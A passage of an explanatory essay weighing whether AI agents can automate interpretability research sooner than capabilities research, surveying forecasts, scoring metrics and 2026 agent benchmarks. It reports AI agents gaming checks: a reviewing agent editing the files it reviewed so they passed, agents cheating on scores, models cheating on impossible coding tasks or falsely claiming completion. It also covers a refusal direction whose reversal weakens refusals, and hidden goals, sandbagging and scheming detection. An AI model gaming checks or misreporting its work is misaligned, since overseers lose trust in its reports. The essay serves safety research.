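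Another commenter objected that the ratings assume capabilities research needs less taste and creativity, and that they cover only improvements to today's kind of language model, leaving out breakthroughs like the transformer, the network design behind these models. The forecaster agreed that the forecast would be much less relevant if the most important advances came from elsewhere. That seems right, and it makes the contrast between the fields less clear. Inventing the transformer was presumably nothing like tuning a learning rate, and a fairer comparison may be inventing a new kind of interpretability.

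Even if every rating were right, the totals wouldn't show how much sooner one area would be automated than another. A gap of 0.7 points between interpretability and post-training might mean three years or three weeks. The forecaster concedes that a jump in AI's abilities could speed up all ten areas almost at once, in which case their order would hardly matter.

### Other rankings

In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research distinguishes automating procedures that humans have already designed from automating the research that produces new ones. The forecast averages these two parts of interpretability together. Interpretability has many existing procedures, such as labelling features, combining them into circuits and checking whether a label is accurate. Hobbhahn describes a common pattern in which people answer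 a hard conceptual question and then quickly automate the rest.

Hobbhahn gives three examples of new research, in order of difficulty. An agent could soon take over small variations on a method, such as training sparse autoencoders with different activation functions (the simple formulas that determine how strongly each feature responds). A harder job would be to invent a better way of labelling features and compare it rigorously with the old one. The hardest would be to develop a completely new approach to interpretability, which Hobbhahn expects to be "significantly harder to automate than the median capability research project".

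That is Hobbhahn's only direct comparison between the two fields, and it is somewhat unfair because it compares the most difficult part of interpretability with a typical capabilities project. Finding a new interpretability paradigm may well be harder to automate than improving a training recipe, but so may finding a new paradigm for building models. Trying out autoencoder variants could easily be simpler than the median capabilities project, but Hobbhahn doesn't compare the two.

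Hobbhahn thinks a safety field could get a head start, and gives the example of building tests of model behaviour. In that example, specialised AI systems might produce millions of good tests at least one model generation before AI can automate AI research in general. Hobbhahn makes no such prediction for interpretability. The forecast also puts tests for dangerous capabilities first among the safety areas.

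*Which technical AI safety fields are going to be automated first?*, a 2026 LessWrong post, rates interpretability more favourably. Its author was moving into safety research at the time and calls the exercise rough. The post considers which of ten safety fields an AI with superhuman coding and reasoning would take over from start to finish. Each field gets up to five points for feedback and up to five for companies' incentive to automate it. Mechanistic interpretability gets five for feedback and four for incentive, the highest total. The post still ranks it second, behind scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI on work that people can't easily check), because automating the other fields depends on oversight.

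The LessWrong author gave interpretability five out of five for feedback, while the forecast gave it 3.88 out of ten. On the forecast's scale, the LessWrong author's scores would be roughly 10 for feedback and 8 for incentive. Using those scores in the forecast raises interpretability's total from 5.53 to 7.55 and moves it past agent software into first place. But the LessWrong author scored only safety fields. Someone that generous might also give agent software top marks on both factors, raising its total to 8.15.

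The two authors probably disagree because they have different work in mind. The LessWrong author is mostly thinking of adjusting the settings of existing methods and of steering, where a researcher can look at what the model writes. The same author says in a comment that interpretability needs a breakthrough from people before its other tasks become easier to check. Both authors expect variations on existing methods to be easy for agents and new methods to be hard, so the post is closer to Hobbhahn's than its scores suggest.

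*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) avoids this problem by sorting tasks instead of fields. It sorts them by how easily someone can check the result, how well specified the task is, how quickly feedback arrives, how much training data exists and how many kinds of knowledge the task requires. Training a sparse autoencoder on a chosen layer with given settings is in the easiest class to automate, which Africa expected in March 2026 to be almost fully automated within six to twelve months. Working out what a feature or circuit really represents is in a harder class, open-ended technical work. Another class includes deciding whether a model's "persona" is best understood as a cluster of activations. For that class, Africa expects AI to make people perhaps twice as fast, with no big jump for at least 18 months.

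Capabilities tasks would presumably spread across the same classes. Running a training script with given settings is as well specified as training an autoencoder, and choosing what a lab should work on next requires judgement in either field. The comparison therefore depends on how much of each field's progress relies on the harder classes. Africa also reports an argument that brute force can partly replace intuition in exploratory machine-learning research. Brute force would help any project where an agent can easily recognise a good result after trying many bad ones, and the examples so far suggest that capabilities research has more such projects.

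### Do the rankings support one another?

*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* and Hobbhahn agree that the more insight-heavy parts of interpretability will be difficult to automate, largely because it is hard to tell whether they have succeeded. But the two sources are not independent. The forecaster chose the seven factors using Hobbhahn's post, an essay by Joe Carlsmith and the interviews by Owen described earlier, and Hobbhahn thanks Carlsmith for conversations that informed the post. The LessWrong author refers readers to the forecast for a deeper comparison of alignment with capabilities research, and begins by assuming that companies will automate capabilities research, with safety research not far behind.

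So the agreement is weaker evidence than several independent forecasts would be, because most of it comes from one argument, that AI will first automate work whose results are easy to check. The argument is plausible and fits the small experiments in the previous section. None of these authors measured how much AI speeds up either field.

The three sources also disagree too much to have simply copied one another. Scalable oversight comes first in the LessWrong ranking but fourth of the five safety areas in the forecast, and Hobbhahn expects many of its projects to be harder to automate than the median capabilities project. The LessWrong ranking puts tests of model behaviour sixth of ten, because designing good ones takes new ideas, while the other two sources place them among the easiest safety work to automate. People who accept the same argument can evidently rank the fields very differently,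 depending on which tasks they picture.

For interpretability, most of the disagreement is about feedback. An agent tuning a sparse autoencoder has a number to improve, but an agent proposing a new method of explaining models needs a way to show that its explanations are better. Hobbhahn thought researchers had struggled for about five years to work out how to judge entirely new interpretability approaches and still had a long way to go.

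## Can interpretability results be scored as reliably as capability gains?

Work is easier to automate when people can tell whether it succeeded. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith sorts research into three kinds by how people judge this. In the first, researchers try to raise a number, such as accuracy on a test. Normal science has no single number to raise, but researchers can test whether an idea predicts the results of experiments. In conceptual research, people can only think and argue, because no experiment or proof will settle the question before they have to decide. Relativity was hard to think of, but it isn't conceptual research in this sense, because physicists could check Einstein's mathematics and test his predictions.

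Both fields contain work of all three kinds:

| How people judge the work | Interpretability | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| A number to raise | Lower a sparse autoencoder's loss | Lower a small model's bits per byte |
| Normal science | Work out how a model gets from Dallas to Austin | Work out why a technique helps a small model but hurts a large one |
| Conceptual research | Decide what should count as an explanation | Decide what kind of system should replace today's language models |

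Carlsmith classifies circuit analysis and auditing a model for a hidden objective as normal science. The other entries apply his definitions to tasks from both fields. He thinks a lot of capabilities research aims to improve a metric, and that this kind of work is the easiest to evaluate. But he is also fairly optimistic about evaluating normal science, because people have a good record of judging it in physics and biology.

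On this view, interpretability is somewhat harder to judge than much of capabilities research, but the problem isn't hopeless. Interpretability would be as easy to judge if researchers had a metric that tracked the quality of an explanation.

### What the usual scores miss

Interpretability researchers have plenty of numbers. For sparse autoencoders, the most basic is reconstruction error, which they often report as explained variance:

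explained variance = 1 − Σ‖h − D(z)‖² / Σ‖h − h̄‖²

As before, h and D(z) are the original and rebuilt activations, and h̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1.

A high score doesn't show that the features are the ones the model uses, because many sets of features can rebuild the same activations. Someone can correctly describe a place as three kilometres north and three kilometres east, or as 4.2 kilometres northeast. The penalty on large entries in z pushes the autoencoder towards the shorter description. But if the model uses north and east as separate features, the shorter description doesn't identify them.

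*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the four leading designs found only 7–9% of those features, even though they explained about 71% of the variance.

The prediction score for feature labels doesn't test whether a feature has any effect on the model. A high score may not even mean that the autoencoder learned much. Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which they had restricted the feature directions or activation patterns to random values. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, which tests whether a handful of features is enough to identify a property such as the language of a text. On causal editing they did slightly better than the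 ordinary ones, at 0.73 against 0.72.

Using more scores doesn't automatically make interpretability results reliable to score. SAEBench, a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, measures their quality in six ways, but *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) treats all six as proxies for what researchers want, which is features that match meaningful concepts. Scores can also rise while other problems appear. Wider autoencoders reconstruct activations better and have more interpretable features, according to *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), but widening them can also split one concept across several features.

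For circuits, the usual score is faithfulness, which measures how much of the model's behaviour survives when only the circuit works normally. The researcher replaces everything outside the circuit with activations from another source and measures the model's preference M for the right answer. One common version is

faithfulness = (M(circuit only) − M(everything replaced)) / (M(full model) − M(everything replaced))

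A score of 1 means the circuit reproduces the full effect. Barez and colleagues report that circuits typically account for 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour and that the parts left out may handle unusual cases.

Faithfulness is closer to what researchers care about than reconstruction error, because it tests the explanation by intervening on the model. But the score depends on whether the researcher replaces the parts the explanation leaves out with activations from other prompts, average activations or zeros. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) describes tests on models whose mechanisms are known. On one task, the worse of two equally large circuits got the higher faithfulness score in 4.5% of comparisons when the replacements came from other prompts, 9.9% when they were averages and 18.2% when they were zeros. In other cases a circuit scored higher than the known mechanism even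 though it reproduced much less of the model's behaviour.

An average can also hide complete failures on particular inputs, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out. Researchers usually report the score without a margin of error. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) added confidence intervals and found that some apparent differences between methods had no statistical support.

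There are stricter tests, such as causal scrubbing. A researcher swaps in activations from every input that the explanation treats as equivalent, and the model's behaviour should stay the same if the explanation is right. Few explanations are likely to pass. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that one condition of causal scrubbing was much harder to meet than the usual test, even in models trained specifically to be easy to interpret.

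An error rate of 4.5% isn't bad for a human comparing two circuits. It is worse for an agent that tries hundreds of circuits and keeps the one with the best score, since that circuit is more likely than the others to have a score that is too high. Capabilities research has a similar problem with random variation between training runs, but a researcher can repeat the comparison with new seeds and average the results. Averaging doesn't help if the scoring method itself ranks the wrong circuit higher.

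Researchers discovered several of these faults by using artificial data or models with known answers. Interpretability therefore has some ground truth that agents could practise on. But a method that finds the planted mechanism in an artificial model may not find the real one in an ordinary model such as Claude, where researchers have no known answer to check against. Capabilities researchers face a similar gap between small and large models, but they can train the large model and measure its loss.

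### Using published explanations as the answer key

For ordinary models, the closest thing to an answer key is the analyses human experts have published. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, a March 2026 preprint, Tal Haklay and colleagues tested an agent against six published circuit analyses. The models ranged from GPT-2 small to LLaMA-7B, which has seven billion weights, and the tasks included picking the right name in a sentence, completing acronyms and tracking which object is in which box.

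The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.1, started with a list of the circuit's components and had to work out what each one did. It could patch activations, see which words an attention head attended to, and see which words a component's output made more likely. In each round it looked at the latest results, wrote three to five hypotheses and chose new experiments. Across all runs it made 6,382 tool calls, or about 14 per component. Claude then grouped components with similar roles, and GPT-5 judged whether the descriptions matched the published ones.

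The agent did fairly well, though it rarely matched the experts completely. But a much simpler system did about as well. For that system, Haklay and colleagues gave the same Claude model a fixed batch of experimental results and asked it to explain each component in one go, without running its own experiments.

Possible explanations are that the agent's experiments didn't add much or that the score couldn't measure what they added. The agent often tested whether a pattern held for new kinds of prompt, for example by replacing the people in a sentence with companies, but scoring by comparison with the published answer gives no credit for that.

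Claude may also have already known some of the answers. When the researchers asked, it listed the heads in the name-picking circuit from memory, with their exact positions and roles. During the experiment, it hadn't mentioned recognising the task and had mostly avoided the published terms. For the box-tracking task, it showed no sign of having memorised the paper, but it could guess a similar mechanism without running any experiments.

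To find out how much Claude relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the evidence. They mixed each real result with a scrambled version of itself:

(1 − α) × real result + α × scrambled result

An agent that only recited the paper would do equally well at any α. Accuracy barely fell until α passed 0.7 and then fell a lot, so the systems used the evidence. The nearly steady accuracy below 0.7 is harder to interpret, because Claude might have filled the gaps from memory or detected the real pattern through the noise.

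The answer key was also wrong in places, or at least incomplete. Earlier researchers had called one head in the model Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the token (roughly, the word) just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 examples of ordinary text, the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of them. The label may still be reasonable for the sentences in the original task, but an agent that noticed the other 58% would have lost marks for it.

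The NanoGPT speedrun doesn't have this problem, because a faster training run counts as an improvement even if it differs from what an expert did.

### Scoring explanations without an answer key

Haklay and colleagues propose a replacement score that needs no human explanation. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change what the model does. A head's weights have two parts. One part, KQ, determines which words the head reads from, and the other, OV, determines what it does with the information. The researchers swap each part separately and measure how far the model's predictions for the next token move:

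distance = ½(√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For each pair of heads, it is averaged over 40 examples.

The distances then give a score for any way of grouping the heads. For each head, let a be its average distance to the others in its group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. Its silhouette score is

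s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

which is close to 1 when the head clearly belongs in its group and negative when it would fit better elsewhere. The researchers averaged this over all the heads in five of the tasks:

| Task | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent, average | Agent, best run | One-shot, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| Names, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
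| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 |

The experts' groupings scored better than random ones on every task, which suggests that the score measures something real. On four of the five tasks, groupings with better scores also agreed more with the experts' groupings. On the fifth, the name task on Pythia-160M, score and agreement were almost unrelated.

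But the score tests only whether an explanation groups the right heads together, not whether it correctly describes what they do, so an agent could group the heads perfectly and describe every group wrongly. An agent rewarded for this score could also run the swaps itself and let a standard clustering program choose the groups, which would earn a good score without any understanding. Haklay and colleagues present the score as a proof of concept and say that it doesn't fix all the problems they found.

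Another approach is to check the research instead of the answer. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner et al., 2026) describes MechEvalAgent, a reviewing agent from Chenhao Tan's group. It checks whether the conclusions follow from the evidence, whether the code runs and gives the reported results, and whether the findings hold for new inputs or models. The group tested it on 30 pieces of interpretability research: ten agent-produced replications of published studies, ten agent-produced investigations of open questions, and ten pieces written by humans.

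More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed a coherence check. In one project, an agent repeated the study of the name-picking circuit and concluded that its results strongly supported the hypothesis. But the agent had measured that the circuit kept −4.2% of the model's preference for the right name, which means the circuit on its own slightly favored the wrong one. In another project, removing the supposedly important circuit did only 0.73 times as much damage as removing random components.

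MechEvalAgent agreed with human reviewers more than 80% of the time, but versions that could only read the projects, without running their code, agreed about 45% of the time. The full agent caught 67 of the 87 failures the reviewers found and reported 51 others. If all 51 are real, the reviewers missed more than a third of the total. The agent usually took under half an hour to review agent-written projects and about an hour for human-written ones, while the human reviewers averaged 2.2 hours.

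This is good evidence that agents can do a lot of the checking that Tan called the bottleneck. But a project can pass every check and still offer a shallow or misleading explanation, and Bai and colleagues don't claim otherwise. The comparison also relies on three human reviewers, all of whom co-wrote the paper, with only one assigned to each project. In early runs, the reviewing agent sometimes edited the files it was reviewing so that they would pass, even though its instructions forbade this. Tan said in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* that his group didn't know how to evaluate MechEvalAgent itself.

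### Rewarding explanations that help

It may be possible to score interpretability results without defining a good explanation. The best approach may be the proposal mentioned earlier, from a 2025 case study of interpretability, to reward a method for how much it helps a second agent. Someone who understands a model should be able to predict its behaviour more accurately, or with less work, than someone who can only run it.

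Let M be the model under study and I an interpretability method that a research agent has invented. The method first examines M and produces an interpretation v = I(M), much as researchers train a sparse autoencoder once and then use it for many purposes. Its reward is

R = E_t [ R_t ( E_x [ I(x, t, v) ] ) ]

where t is a task drawn from a large pool, x is one case of that task, and I(x, t, v) is the answer that the method gives with the help of the interpretation. R_t scores the answers on task t, and E means an average.

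In the proposed protocol, a second agent attempts each task twice, once with only the model and once with v as well. The score depends on

gain = performance with v − performance without v

saving = computation without v − computation with v

and the total over all tasks is the research agent's reward. The cost of producing v doesn't count, because many tasks share it. The research agent develops its method on some tasks and gets its score from others that it has never seen. That should stop it from building a separate trick for each task. The case study's author thinks about 25 tasks would be enough.

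One suggested task is to estimate how much each worked example in a prompt helps the model solve a new problem. The usual measure is the Shapley value, a weighted average of the improvement from adding that example to every possible selection of the others. Ten examples make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 selections, so testing each on 200 new problems takes 204,800 runs of the model. Researchers only have to do this once, and can then compare any method's predictions with the correct values. If an interpretation shows which examples the model uses, the second agent might get close to those values after a few hundred runs, but an interpretation that merely sounds convincing would not reduce the number of runs needed.

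This avoids most of the problems above. There's no expert answer to memorise, the description has to be useful, and a random autoencoder that does well on labels should score poorly here if it doesn't help. It would give a large part of interpretability research a score to improve.

But the metric would reward understanding only if understanding were the best way to score well. The author gives a 5% chance that success would mean translating a network completely into a form people can understand, and a 35% chance that it would mean a decomposition that accounts for much of the model's performance. The author also gives a 25% chance that the result would be a bag of task-specific tools that offer no systematic insight, and a 15% chance that methods which only study behaviour would win on every task. The remaining 20% covers everything else. So even the author thinks high scores are about as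 likely to come without much insight as with it.

The reward also can't cover some of the tasks that matter most for safety, such as finding situations in which a model behaves badly. At the scale of automated research, another AI model would have to judge which behaviour is bad. With enough training, the research agent would learn what this judge wrongly counts as bad, and its methods would explain the judge's biases instead of the network. The author therefore rules out model judges as training targets and restricts the tasks to ones whose answers a program can check.

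The hope is that methods trained on checkable tasks will also work on tasks that can't be checked. The author thinks this is plausible for telling deliberate underperformance from honest failure, because some training tasks would involve finding out what a model can do at its best. It is less plausible for detecting a plan that unfolds over a much longer period than any training example, because training would never have rewarded the method for finding one.

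### When a safety problem gets a benchmark

How much difference a good score makes is partly an empirical question, and Anthropic has tested it in a neighbouring area. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten kinds of bad behaviour to reduce in small open models, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Each problem came with three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

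closed = (score − baseline) / (perfect score − baseline)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and shared the results.

The agents made progress on all ten problems. Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large.

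Twenty-eight human safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

The comparison somewhat favored the agents, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' best result was also the highest of about 150 scored attempts, which makes it look better than it is. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human proposals averaged 20%, but the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. Still, the agents did useful safety research with little help, and they cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

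The score also let through methods that weakened the models' general abilities. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly harmed these abilities, but their test could miss drops of up to 11 to 13 percentage points. The models' ability to follow instructions fell under all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. A separate monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents retraining the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

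All this depended on humans, who chose which behaviours to study and read about 25 questions and 25 model answers from each benchmark before accepting it. They also chose several benchmarks, which mattered because improving a single one didn't lead to improvements elsewhere. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, argues that designing such measures is often the hardest part of empirical alignment research. When considering automation, he groups this design work with conceptual research. He expects AI agents to become good at raising safety scores at about the same time as they become good at capabilities research, since the skills are nearly the same.

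None of the ten problems was an interpretability problem, but the agents did use interpretability tools. On flattery, they steered the model's activations to get cleaner training examples. On jailbreaks, they edited the direction in the model's activations that is linked to refusing requests. So when interpretability is used to change behaviour, it can be scored reliably by how the behaviour changes. But that score doesn't go up when agents explain why the steering worked or find something that the model's behaviour hasn't revealed.

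### Claims that are dangerous to test

Charlie Griffin, who works on AI safety at the UK AI Security Institute, thinks some safety research may lack a good score because the most informative test is often the most dangerous, as he points out in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026). For example, giving a new drug to a patient shows directly whether it works, but the patient may die. Testing it on cells in a dish is safe but much less informative.

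Capabilities researchers can move gradually from safe tests to direct ones. To train an AI to make money, they could have it manage a pretend trading account, then a real one, and then try to increase the value of a company by any legal means. The risks grow at each step, but a reckless company could survive a few failures and learn from them. (Griffin claims only that getting this feedback is fairly safe, and the resulting AI might still be dangerous.) An equally direct test of alignment would be to release a superintelligent AI and see whether it causes a catastrophe.

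Most interpretability claims can be tested safely. For example, a researcher who thinks a model represents Texas as an intermediate step from Dallas to Austin can test this by replacing that representation with one for California. But it would be too dangerous to directly test some claims about powerful models, such as what one would do if it had a real chance to escape human control. Researchers can instead train a weaker model to have a hidden goal and see whether their methods find it. This test is safe and has a known answer, but a planted goal may look quite different inside the network from one that developed by itself.

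So Griffin's argument doesn't apply to most day-to-day interpretability work, but it applies strongly to the final use of that work, which is deciding whether a powerful model is safe. We want interpretability to have a head start mainly so that we can make that decision.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on problems of judgement than on danger. It distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts agree on what counts as success, from fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people can recognise a picture of a bus even though they can't say exactly what makes it one. The troublesome fuzzy tasks are those where human judgement is also systematically wrong.

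According to Bowkis and colleagues, alignment research has more fuzzy tasks than capabilities research, because capabilities researchers can usually measure the property they want. Alignment researchers have to rely on proxies, such as measurements of a model's internals, and then judge what these imply. If human reviewers often get that judgment wrong, agents trained on their approval will produce research whose remaining mistakes are the ones reviewers don't notice.

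Combining results is another such task. Suppose ten interpretability studies each halve the odds that a new model is secretly scheming, starting from even odds. If the studies are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 1,024, a chance of about 0.1%. But if all ten used the same sparse autoencoder, and it failed to pick up the relevant feature, they may be worth little more than one study, which would leave the chance close to one in three. Every result could be correct and the combined conclusion still badly wrong. Automated research makes this more likely, because agents that share weights and training tend to make the same mistakes.

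Interpretability includes tasks at both ends of this range. Measuring the effect of a patch is crisp. Naming a feature is fuzzy, but people can check the name against new examples. Deciding that a model isn't deceptive because no "deception" feature was active is fuzzy and very hard to supervise. The argument of Bowkis and colleagues therefore suggests that agents could produce huge numbers of sound experiments without making people much better at drawing the conclusions those experiments were meant to support. It doesn't show that AI will be slow to automate most interpretability experiments.

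It's unclear how much of the field depends on being able to score results reliably. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment is not solved* that his team spent much of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress. But he thinks automating alignment research may not require solving them first.

### Capability benchmarks are proxies too

Someone could reply that capabilities research has the same problems. A model can do well on a benchmark without being very useful, and agents can fake progress in either field. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished. Capabilities researchers also have to make fuzzy judgements, such as which ideas deserve a large training run.

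If cheating and flattery also make agents unreliable at capabilities research, Carlsmith expects them to delay its automation and give companies a strong reason to fix them. Some of the fixes should then help safety research. He takes only limited comfort from this, because mistakes in capabilities research usually do less harm. A team that wastes money on a failed training run can try again, but it may not get a second attempt after wrongly arguing that a dangerous model is safe.

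Mistakes about capabilities also tend to be discovered. A model that only looks good on benchmarks will disappoint its users, and if enough of them leave, its developer will see its revenue fall. Griffin notes that it's hard to judge a research idea in isolation, but that in capabilities research its quality eventually shows up in performance or profit.

This correction is slow and rather crude. An agent can't learn much from a quarterly revenue figure that depends on hundreds of decisions, and customers may pay for a model that flatters them. But the correction doesn't have to be precise, because developers can use quick benchmarks from day to day and replace the ones that stop predicting what customers want.

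Safety benchmarks may be harder to keep useful in this way. The training runs in Anthropic's experiment took half an hour, but Chen and colleagues expect that some failures of future models will appear only during work that lasts days. They worry that alignment will then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

Interpretability could get the same kind of correction wherever people use it for something with a visible result. If an engineer uses an explanation to fix a fault and the fault remains, the explanation was probably wrong or incomplete. But if a detector for scheming never goes off, everyday use won't show whether the model is honest or the detector doesn't work.

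## How much interpretability research can AI agents do now?

An interpretability project has roughly four stages: choosing a question, running experiments, interpreting the results and, sometimes, inventing a new method. Several groups tested agents on parts of this work in 2026. Agents can now run most standard experiments without help. They often interpret the results correctly, but they make mistakes that a careful student would catch. Hardly anyone has tested whether they can invent methods.

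### Finding one feature among 131,072

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a concept, such as Portuguese, cats, job postings or clinical symptoms, and requires it to submit the one feature that best represents it. The features come from a public sparse autoencoder that splits the activations of one layer of Gemma-2-9B-IT, a Google model with nine billion weights, into 131,072 features. The agent can write any texts and look up which features they activate. For example, it might write a sentence in Portuguese, the same sentence in Spanish and an English sentence about Portugal, then look for a feature that activates only on the Portuguese. Ten agents tried 20 concepts three times each, for a total of 600 investigations.

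The researchers compared every submission with a reference feature that experts had chosen, using texts the agent hadn't seen. They gave each submission three scores. The rank score measures how prominent the feature is among all 131,072 when the model reads about the concept:

rank score = 100 × 2r_expert / (r_agent + r_expert)

Here r is a feature's average rank, where 1 is the most active. If the expert's feature has an average rank of 10 and the agent's has an average rank of 30, the agent scores 50.

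Selectivity measures whether the feature responds to the concept and not to similar things:

selectivity = 100 × max(0, 2 × AUROC − 1)

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen text expressing the concept activates the feature more than a randomly chosen control text does. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, which corresponds to a score of 0.

For steering, GPT-4o rates from 0 to 4 how far the steered model's output expresses the concept. The researchers subtract the rating for normal output or for steering in a random direction, whichever is higher:

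steering = 100 × max(0, (T_feature − max(T_normal, T_random)) / 4)

The overall score is the average of the three:

| Agent | Rank | Selectivity | Steering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reference | 100.00 | 98.92 | 57.75 | 85.56 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.30 | 92.91 | 30.26 | 65.82 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.35 | 91.89 | 28.99 | 65.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.45 | 92.01 | 29.66 | 65.04 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.21 | 90.11 | 31.47 | 62.93 |
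| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.25 | 90.90 | 26.55 | 62.57 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 69.49 | 86.78 | 22.43 | 59.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.65 | 90.03 | 30.16 | 57.28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.63 | 84.19 | 23.19 | 54.34 |
| GLM-5.2 | 47.66 | 84.85 | 24.28 | 52.27 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.92 | 83.36 | 20.54 | 50.27 |

The top three agents are too close to rank, since their scores varied by up to about two points between runs. All of them are good at finding a feature that distinguishes the concept from its neighbours, but they are far behind the experts on steering.

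On steering, where the agents seem to have done worst, they couldn't steer the model before submitting. They saw only activations and ranks, and had to guess which feature would change the model's writing. Some of the experts' features came from ready-made steering presets on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, so people had presumably already seen them work. A human researcher would normally try steering with several candidates and keep the best. An agent that could do the same might close much of the gap with the experts.

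The agents also misread measurements they did have, which is harder to excuse. In one search for a Portuguese feature, Claude Opus 5 wrote a well-matched set of sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and English. It then submitted a feature that activated more strongly on the English sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81), and scored 13.9 overall. GLM-5.2, looking for a feature for clinical symptoms, tested its candidate on a patient's medical history that mentioned no symptoms. The candidate activated at 70.25 because it was a feature for the format of medical records, but the agent dismissed this activation as negligible.

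Both agents had designed the right experiment but drawn the wrong conclusion from it. They don't always make this mistake. Claude Opus 5 found a promising cat feature that activated at 32.92 on sentences about cats, then tested it on "Copycat killer" and got 44.00. It correctly concluded that the feature detected the letters "cat", and chose a better one.

More searching didn't reliably help. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about 115 texts per investigation and came seventh, while Kimi K3 wrote 39 and came first.

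The scores are also open to dispute. For Portuguese, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted a feature with perfect selectivity that steered slightly better than the expert's (88.8 against 85.0). When asked for a four-line poem, the steered model wrote four coherent Portuguese lines with Sol's feature and six with the expert's. But Sol's feature activates weakly, so its rank score was 4 and its overall score only 64.2. Someone who wanted the model to write Portuguese might reasonably prefer Sol's feature.

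Agents that do better on general tests also tend to do better on interpretability tasks. Tan and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.80 between agents' overall scores and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined measure of general ability. The estimate is rough because it includes at most ten agents, and a 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.3 to 0.95. Still, it suggests that agents get better at interpretability mainly by improving in general. As with OpenAI's neuron explanations, this would help automate interpretability research without giving it an advantage over capabilities research.

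### Explaining features and circuits

In *SAEScientist-Bench*, agents start from a concept and look for a matching feature. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents InterpAgent, which can also start from a feature and find a label. The agent begins with an ordinary one-shot label and writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't. It scores the label on seven measures, looks at where the label did worst and revises it, up to four times.

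One feature's original label was "Knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". The agent noticed that the feature responded to informal French, and every revised label mentioned this. When very different labels did about equally well, the agent reported that the feature had several meanings instead of choosing one.

A revised label beat the original for 83% of features when Claude 4 Sonnet ran the system, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 64% with GPT-4o mini. But each comparison had one original label and up to four revised ones, so a revised label would win 80% of the time by chance if all five were equally good. On one layer, Gemini's fourth revision won for 20.0% of features and its original label for 20.5%. On another layer, the figures were 13% and 21%. Revision can fix a bad label, as in the French example, but the win rates don't show that it usually does.

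InterpAgent's search for features has better support. It takes groups of prompts, such as texts in different languages, and runs a statistical test on every feature to find those that respond more to one group than to the rest. Another model then screens the candidates and keeps between 0.2% and 4%. The features it kept were significantly more active on the matching prompts for all five language families tested, and for coding, mathematics and harmful content. The system also worked on a model's ordinary neurons, without a sparse autoencoder, and found some neurons that researchers had previously identified by hand.

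In one safety demonstration, InterpAgent looked for features connected with explosives and found a direction that seemed to contribute to the model's refusals. Reversing the direction made the model less likely to refuse a dangerous request, while harmless answers and an unrelated refusal stayed the same. This tested causation, but on only a few prompts. The user also had to know what to look for, because someone must sort the prompts into groups before the search.

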